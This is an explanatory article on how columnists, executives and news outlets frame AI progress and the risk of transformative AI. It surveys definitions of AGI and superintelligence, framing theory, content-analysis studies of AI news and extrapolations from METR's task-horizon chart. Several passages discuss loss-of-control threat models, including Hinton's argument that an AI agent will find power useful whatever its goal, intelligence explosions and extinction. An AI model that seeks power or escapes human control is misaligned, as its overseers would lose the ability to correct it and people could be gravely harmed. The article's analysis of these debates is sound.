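# How media and elite commentary frame recent AI progress and the risk of transformative AI

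## What the commentary claims, who writes it and where it appears

Elite commentary on artificial intelligence (AI) is published argument by people with privileged access to an audience, such as newspaper columnists, editorial boards, company executives, prominent scientists and officials. Since 2023, these writers have debated whether the latest AI systems should change what the public expects of much more powerful ones. They usually start from a recent event, such as a record test score, a solved mathematical problem, a resignation or a security breach. Some expect an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few years, some fear that people will lose control of the machines, and others think AI companies' claims are advertising.

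### The vocabulary

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has used "transformative AI" since 2016 to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers take this to mean something much smaller, partly because it sounds so similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than anything the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars produced.

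The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what a machine can do, and the entry *Transformative AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong explicitly distinguishes them from transformative AI on that basis. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but rival definitions measure different things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal with 33 authors, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and tests for it with a battery like those psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers to define AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises that wording for leaving out physical tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, also lists definitions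 based on economic results, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or 10% growth in world output.

The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against six positions on what AGI is. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric definitions, those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, or those that rank systems on a ladder of capability. The economic definitions could not settle it without data on jobs replaced, and the sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual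 verdicts carry little weight today, but the finding that the verdict depends on the definition still holds.

Superintelligence is a higher standard. A widely cited definition, repeated in an overview by IEEE, the engineering association, requires a system to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the machine with large organisations of people instead of with an individual. By either standard, excelling in one field is not enough. Elon Musk was responding to a single mathematical proof when he posted on 22 November 2026 that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

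The term "recursive self-improvement" has a strong and a weak sense, which causes a good deal of confusion because claims that it has begun and that it has not can both be true. In the strong sense, used in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in that essay that nobody had reached this point and that it was not inevitable. In the weak sense, the term covers any loop in which AI tools speed up the research that produces better AI tools. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says such a loop already runs in some form. It reserves the phrase "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

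Existential risk, finally, is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. It concerns a possible outcome of the developments the other terms describe, several steps removed from them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the stages separately. AI may automate most AI research without setting off an explosion, because each further advance may take more effort than the last. Systems that outthink people may still not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Loss of control could lead to a range of catastrophes, the most extreme being extinction.

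Columns seldom have room for such distinctions. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) uses most of this vocabulary in a Guardian column of about a thousand words, published on 22 August and reprinted in his newsletter *History of the Present*. He opens with recursive self-improvement, which experts in Silicon Valley expect within a couple of years. A few lines later he uses the phrase "artificial superintelligence is just around the corner", and in the next paragraph he describes investors gambling on AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In between, he cites estimates of the chance of extinction, including 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who chose that figure because he had no idea how to estimate the real one. Garton Ash goes on to endorse an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown.

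Two steps in this chain need their own arguments. Garton Ash supports the step from superintelligence to lost control with Hinton's point that an AI agent will find power useful whatever goal people give it. For the step from AI that trains its successors to superintelligence, he relies on what the experts expect, though he allows that they may all be wrong. His own estimate is more modest than the ones he quotes. He puts the chance of "some disaster" above 90% and gives an attack on critical infrastructure as an example. That risk might justify a slowdown by itself, but this case doesn't depend on superintelligence, so a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming could still accept it.

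### Frames

Communication researchers call such choices framing. Entman defined it in *Framing* (1993) as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American foreign news during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

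Garton Ash's column contains all four. The problem is a class of AI agents that their makers cannot reliably control. The causes are competition for profit between companies and for power between the United States and China. The judgement is against "human folly", and the remedy is a collective slowdown. Entman noted that writers also make an idea more salient by tying it to a familiar symbol, which here is Hiroshima. The headline in *Wednesday 26 August, 2026* (2026), a blog post that recommended the column, is a question about whether even a disaster on that scale would make humankind protect itself.

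A text need not perform every function. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Hassabis. The statement defines a problem and hints at a remedy. It gives no cause, culprit, probability or date, which presumably made it easier for people who disagree about these to sign. On the same day the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That headline frames the companies' publicity as the problem and the signatories' commercial interest as its cause.

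A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman's evidence for this was an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the subjects told that a programme was certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% of those told that the same programme would let 400 die. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it has influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs.

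### Genres and their checks

Forms of AI commentary differ in who reviews the text before publication. The usual arrangements are as follows, though practice varies between outlets.

| Genre | Whose view it carries | Who usually checks it before publication |
|---|---|---|
| News report | The reporter's account of events and of other people's claims | Editors, sometimes also fact-checkers and lawyers |
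| Signed column | The writer's | An opinion editor, who looks at facts and legal risk and leaves the conclusion to the writer |
| Unsigned editorial | The publication's | The editorial board, which settles the position together |
| Executive essay | The company's or its leader's | Colleagues, communications staff and company lawyers |
| Social-media post | The poster's | Usually nobody |
| Official speech | The government's or the office-holder's | Speechwriters and the departments that clear the text |

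A text that has been checked more is not always more faithful to its source. In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the moment. Scientific American quoted that sentence in full. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging a global pause, though it had argued only for having the option. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) lost the essay's hedge about timing when it closed with the line that AI that builds itself "is on the horizon".

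The essay also gained standing as others wrote about it. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it a "significant report" and arguably the most important of several recent developments at Anthropic. Yet much of its evidence consists of internal figures that the company published, as Nolan pointed out, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did attach caveats, though these are easily lost when a writer wants a single number. It conceded, for instance, that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

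Length and platform are poor indicators of genre. On the day of Musk's nine-word post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long essay on the same network, also without outside editing. Signed columns vary as much. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, a column in The New Indian Express on 27 November 2026, sets aside the fear of extinction and focuses on the worry that machines will make people irrelevant.

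### The common form of the argument

In most of these texts, the writer reports a new result, applies a rule that connects it to the future, revises an expectation and ends with a demand. Anthropic reports in its essay that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could do 12-hour tasks. Assuming the trend continues, the company expects AI to manage tasks in 2027 that would take a person weeks, and possibly to build its own successors later. It asks for the option to pause.

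Other writers follow the same pattern with different material. Wang cited the November proof and argued that AI research is intellectually easier than the problem the proof solved, as Business Today reported in *'Superintelligence is...'*. A columnist in The Spectator Australia started with the one-in-four chance of catastrophe that AI's builders give, and demanded only that newspapers give the subject as much space as a three-week heatwave.

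The rule needs the closest reading, because the result is often true and the expectation often follows once the rule is accepted. Chan and colleagues state such a rule explicitly. They ask what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, and let *r* stand for the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns gradually slow progress. If it is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If it is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough automated research labour to make the next round faster.

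The estimates they cite put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Either condition could fail. The limited data suggest that no such explosion is possible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. A reader can dispute each input to this rule, which isn't possible with a phrase as vague as "just around the corner".

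The demand needs a further premise about what people ought to do under uncertainty, because agreement about where AI is heading does not settle how to respond. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion seriously and ask first for standardised reporting to governments and auditors. Garton Ash has a similar expectation but wants development to slow.

### A short chronology

- On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, two months after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development.
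- In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and commentators who had expected a larger jump began to write of a plateau.
- In early 2026 attention turned to coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software on their own for hours at a time.
- In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability, and Chan and colleagues, among them senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, published their paper on an intelligence explosion.
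- On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with Claude and which two independent groups confirmed the next day, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

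## What studies of news coverage have found

Critics often accuse the press of hyping AI. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen (2024), then the institute's director, concluded from earlier research that this criticism is largely right. He wrote that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about what the technology can do, now or in future, at face value. Most of the research he drew on predates the boom in generative AI. Since then, several teams have measured who speaks in AI news, what tone it takes, and how often it mentions human extinction.

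### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns a body of text into counts. Researchers first collect articles, usually by searching a news database for keywords, and their choice of keywords affects the result. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviations "AI" and "KI" because these also match authors' initials, so they may have missed articles that use only the abbreviations. They collected 2,594 articles and dropped about a thousand that mentioned AI only in passing.

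Researchers next write a codebook, a list of questions that trained readers, called coders, answer about every article, with rules for answering them. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used 40 such questions. One was whether benefits or costs dominated the article. Coders counted a benefit whether the writer presented it as certain or only possible, so a promised cure would count as much as a tool that already works in a hospital.

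Because readers differ, several coders classify the same articles separately, and the researchers calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from random coding. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three coders on the Vicsek study generally scored above 0.80. The eleven on the Zai study had the harder task of identifying frames and speakers, and reached 0.70 and 0.72 on a related measure. High agreement shows that the coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules may not capture what ordinary readers take from an article.

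Hand coding becomes expensive beyond a few thousand articles, so many teams use software. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in similar contexts. Older versions ignore word order. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses a newer kind, which represents each word as a point in a space of many dimensions and looks for a small set of building blocks from which to reconstruct those points. The model produces lists of words, which the researchers have to name themselves. One list from their newspaper articles, which they labelled "X-risk Campaigns", includes "doomsday" alongside "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". A count of extinction talk based on that topic would also include opposition to a particular class of weapon.

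Zai and colleagues analysed the same articles by hand and with software, with very different results. Politicians made up 3.2% of the voices in the debate when counted by hand and 32.8% when counted by software. The software counted any named person or body that was the grammatical subject of a sentence, so it could count a minister whom an article merely mentioned as a speaker. Journalists, who rarely name themselves, made up 62.6% of voices in the hand count and 14.6% in the software count. Under both methods, the most common frame was progress, meaning AI's practical uses and dangers in everyday life. But the human coders found mostly favourable versions of that frame and the software found mostly unfavourable ones, probably because it scored combinations of words without their context.

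Large language models can now apply a codebook directly. Researchers measure their precision and recall against a sample that people have coded. Precision is the share of the items a model puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's items that it finds. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A cautious tone in the year before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that featured AI in the headline or first paragraph: 60 from The New York Times, 48 from The Washington Post and 100 from The Wall Street Journal. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but these averages depend heavily on the Journal, which supplied almost half the sample. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles. Costs dominated in 50% of the Post's articles and benefits in 29%, while at the Times costs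 dominated in 43% and benefits in 38%.

Tone also varied with who was quoted. The researchers recorded whether each source had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Sources with a stake included company staff and university scientists who described their own systems.

| Sources cited | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
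| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The data can't show whether developers persuade reporters to be optimistic, because the type of story may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a new product will quote its developers, but one covering a wrongful arrest may have no reason to quote any. In 21% of the articles whose only sources were developers, drawbacks still dominated, and the criticism came from the journalists themselves. The share was 38% at the Times and 7% at the Journal.

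The coders found grandiose language, such as "revolutionary" or comparisons with electricity or fire, in only a small number of articles, often confined to a sentence or two linked to someone developing the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a Times article on how far IBM's Watson had fallen short of its early promise. Over half the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of mass job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

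Nine articles in ten dealt mainly with the present. Of the 41% that compared the present with the future, the great majority predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that quoted no such people. Vicsek and colleagues add that a steady focus on present faults can shape expectations too, since readers may infer that little will change.

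The sample has two limits. By the researchers' count of articles since 2010, coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and was in a dip when they took their sample, so it reflects an unusually sober year. They also coded reporting and opinion together, so their totals are weak evidence about columnists as a group. The most alarmed sentence they quote, about having "spawned something we cannot govern", comes from an opinion column in the Post, and one of the most deflating passages comes from an article by two AI researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

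### Who gets to speak

The idea that industry leads the coverage comes mainly from a 2018 study of British news by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, who found that business voices dominated the debate and called for a wider range of voices. Nielsen's later essay cites similar findings from Canada, where researchers heard "very few critical voices" in the established media. But Fast and Horvitz's study of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 found that largely optimistic coverage became more critical towards the end of that period, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

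Zai and colleagues tested the point about industry on 1,588 articles published between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022. The articles came from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, including the Journal, The Guardian, BILD and Blick. Coders identified every interpretation of AI in an article and recorded who offered it. Journalists offered 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and experts from outside science 6.3%. Excluding journalists, business people offered about 36% and scientists about 31%. Despite this lead, the researchers rejected their hypothesis that business would be clearly ahead of scientists and politicians.

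Critics of AI received little coverage. Interest groups and ordinary citizens made up only a small share of sources, and activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles in the Vicsek sample, compared with 155 that cited someone from a company. Ethics was the least common of the six frames Zai and colleagues looked for. Scientists tended both to promise breakthroughs and to stress how much remained uncertain.

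The two studies' findings on politicians seem to conflict, but both can be right because they measured different things. Zai and colleagues scored what politicians said and found them among the most euphoric speakers. Vicsek and colleagues scored whole articles and found that costs dominated in 63% of those citing politicians or government. A critical article may well quote an optimistic politician. The studies also covered different countries, and each had few cases involving politicians.

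### How often extinction comes up

The largest counts of reported AI harms come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study by a team at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam. The team gathered English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every negative effect of AI that each article reported. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. The model then assigned each summary to a category of risk.

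| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category is fairly broad, including the end of the human race, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war. The 7.2% figure is a share of articles that report some harm, so it overstates how common the category is in AI news generally. Of all 42,853 articles whose text the team obtained, about 2.8% fall into it.

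These figures are very uncertain. The team began with twelve categories and kept only the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. Existential risk ranks fifth among those six, but its rank among all twelve is unknown. Across all the categories, the model's average F1 score was only 0.60, although the two human coders had agreed almost perfectly (0.97). The team also could not download about three quarters of the articles because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample favours free news sites over the subscription papers that carry much elite commentary.

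To code the news stories, the team started with a list of risks compiled from eight government and sixteen company policies, and had to add existential risk because nothing on the list covered it. The press gave the subject a small share of its attention in this period, but it was raising a danger that these policies had left out.

Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, looked at political leaning more closely. It analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but compared political leanings only within the United States. The model did much better with this paper's seven broader categories (F1 0.90), although the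 test set was just 300 summaries.

Right-leaning American outlets reported misuse by malicious actors in 43% of their articles and discrimination or toxic content in 36%, compared with 36% and 25% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets reported social, economic and environmental harm more often, in 37% of articles compared with 26%. The two groups also reported different problems within the same category. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets covered chatbots that favoured "leftists", while left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about crude guardrails and unreliable answers, while right-leaning outlets wrote about annihilation and loss of control.

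That last contrast is based on examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. The second paper does not independently confirm the first, because both come from the same team and use the same database, period and language model. Neither paper covers how prominent the warnings were or whether readers took them in. Hoes and Gilardi have used experiments to approach the latter question.

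### Inevitability and drama

Counting categories can miss an assumption that runs through a whole article. João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for such assumptions in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found that the newspapers amplified hype less than critics suppose, according to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary of their work. A recurring assumption in all three newspapers was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain.

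They propose to describe such coverage as a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI in public, and journalists take part while reporting on it. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change are typical of this drama. Magalhães doesn't think this excuses journalists. He argues that by treating AI as inevitable, they have served the interests of big technology companies and given too little space to people who resist how those companies build and release it.

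The idea explains how an alarmed article and an enthusiastic one can both present the technology as inevitable, which a score for tone cannot explain. It is weaker as a measurement, because a reader who looks for drama in disputes between governments and companies will probably find it.

Anthis and colleagues studied the same subject from the perspective of people who work with AI. They modelled 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part in both years. From these sources they derived three disputes over how to frame AI. The first is about method, specifically whether capable systems come from rules that experts write or emerge from large amounts of data and computing power. The second is about mind, and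 concerns where AI falls between a tool and something like a coworker. The third is a moral dispute over whether to slow development down or speed it up.

Interviewees who engaged with the moral dispute tended to stress either benefits or risks, seldom both. One said he would "switch off completely" at words such as "catastrophic". Anthis and colleagues suggest that public debate simplifies arguments in a similar way. A warning that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate strictly may become just "Superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. As an example, they cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

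If they are right, the demand at the end of a typical column is the part most likely to get lost. But they say they did not measure the effects of frames. The interview evidence is also limited, because the first author recruited the participants from LinkedIn events and coded the transcripts alone.

### Testing the charge of hype

Whether the press hypes AI depends on how hype is defined. For Vicsek and colleagues, hype requires both grandiose promises and a rise in coverage, and they found neither clearly present in 2021 and 2022. Coverage rose soon afterwards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, with peaks in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI-related risks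 rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. But more coverage is not necessarily exaggeration when hundreds of millions of people have started using a product.

Studies disagree on the tone of coverage after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies that found more emphasis on risk and a preprint that found still more positive than negative coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news and cites earlier work that found coverage there more negative than in other regions. Some coverage also exaggerates by describing AI models as if they had human minds. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, an analysis of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, found that such language was present but not dominant and varied more between outlets than between regions.

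These studies give little support to the accusation that journalists mostly gush about AI. They give more support to Nielsen's point about sources, at least for the years before ChatGPT. Company voices appeared in three quarters of the articles in the Vicsek sample, and stories that relied on developers alone were mostly favourable. But journalists do most of the interpreting themselves, and some contradict the people they quote.

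His other complaint, that reporters take technical claims at face value, is harder to test this way because the codebooks cover tone, speakers and types of harm, but not whether a reporter checked a claim before printing it. An article warning that machines are about to outthink everyone would count as negative even if it repeated a company's account of its own model without question. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that pairs very high expectations of AI with catastrophe. Their own definition of hype, taken from the sociology of expectations, covers only enthusiastic promises. They thought this omission mattered less in a sample with few references to existential risk, but added that later coverage appears to have amplified such fears.

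Age is the more serious problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two of the six main studies end before that date.

| Study | Period covered | Sample | Months before ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | 208 articles | All 12 |
| Zai and colleagues | November 2020 – November 2022 | 1,588 articles | All 24 |
| University of Manchester | June 2020 – September 2023 | Three newspapers | 30 of 40 |
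| Anthis and colleagues | January 2018 – June 2024 (news) | 371,312 articles | 59 of 78 |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 – October 2024 | 16,312 articles reporting harms | 11 of 34 |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | January 2022 – October 2024 | 12,385 articles reporting harms | 11 of 34 |

A few samples are more recent. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, and the Journal figures end in December 2025, the latest end date known for any of this work. No content analysis of 2026 coverage has turned up so far, so the counts stop before coding agents became a major story and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Critics have complained about how the press handled the warnings of September 2026, but nobody can yet check those complaints against a count.

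## Arguing from trend lines

Many commentators forecast AI progress by extending the trend in a single chart. The chart, made by METR, plots AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has doubled every few months. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a feature from April 2026, described it as a "discourse-dominating obsession" among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. During 2026, commentators gained a second kind of trend when AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

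### How METR makes the chart

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task that asks for code to match payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

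To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task, six times in the current procedure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each model, giving its chance of success on a task of any length. The curve depends on the logarithm of the length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so it can take this form:

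p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure to express AI capabilities in human terms.

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. With more tasks and newer models, METR (2026) calculated 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

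The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work without help, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, told its readers that AI doubles the time it can "stay on task" every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI becomes "twice as good" in the same period. That phrase has no agreed meaning because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, there is no scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is for temperature. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review wrote in November 2026 that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complicated.

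### Two essays that extend the line

Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), the best-known essay to use the chart, begins with his own job. He wrote that he now tells an AI in everyday language what software he needs, leaves it alone for several hours and comes back to a finished product better than he could have made. He then cited METR's trend, with a doubling every four to seven months and a recent acceleration, and added that GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, had been "instrumental in creating itself". He concluded that the gap between what the public believes about AI and what it can do is "enormous and dangerous".

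The essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer told CNBC that his core message was for workers to start using and experimenting with the tools. He runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, and he invests in others. A reader who follows his advice loses little even if the forecast is wrong. But both his experience and METR's tasks come mostly from software, so together they are weak evidence about law or nursing. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected to Shumer's comparison of AI to the pandemic, and the headline of Fortune's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) accepted only the claim in the essay's title.

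Sequoia Capital, one of the largest venture capital firms, used the trend more boldly in "2026: This is AGI", which Tree of Woe quotes at length in *Well, That Happened Fast*. Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang call agents that work through long tasks "functionally AGI". Assuming that the length of the tasks agents can handle doubles every seven months, they expect agents to "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

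Whether a model can "reliably" do tasks of a given length depends on the success rate required. At its 50% horizon a model fails half the time, and the failures are concentrated in some tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. On the older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

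Sequoia's date of 2028 fits the stricter 80% figure. At seven months per doubling, a horizon of 27 minutes grows to an eight-hour day in about April 2028, while one of 4 hours 49 minutes gets there in the spring of 2026. But an agent that meets the 80% standard still fails one task in five, and few employers would call that reliable. In the formula, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.58, which means Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately, so the seven-second figure only illustrates how gently the curve slopes.

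By 2037 the trend line has passed any task length that could be measured. METR can time people on a task of a few hours and estimate the time for one of a few days, but nobody could time an expert on a task of a hundred years. Work on that scale also involves many people and waiting for results, and METR's tasks include neither.

Tree of Woe's own February 2026 essay follows the chart with "Tick tock" and then turns to GPT-5.3-Codex. It argues that if OpenAI's claim about the model is true, this is the first confirmed case of recursive self-improvement. It is a case only in the weak sense, but the essay moves from there to the "fast takeoff" of AI theory, which requires the strong sense.

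### An extrapolation worked through

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes on the January 2026 tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is 31.3 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. The last column below repeats the calculation from the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is eight and a half doublings short of a month.

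| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

A writer can thus move the date by 17 months by changing where the trend begins, and by longer by changing the success rate. Companies achieved many recent gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A writer who starts the trend in 2024 assumes that such gains will continue at the recent pace, while one who starts it in 2019 treats that pace as partly temporary.

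All three lines also depend on the assumption that growth stays exponential. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would go to infinity on a definite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity to early data is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

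The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which at 131 days per doubling puts the month-long task between April 2027 and January 2028. METR corrected a statistical error in March 2026, but even cutting the starting figure by a fifth would delay that date by only a third of a doubling time. The choice of tasks has mattered more. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for GPT-4 dropped and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

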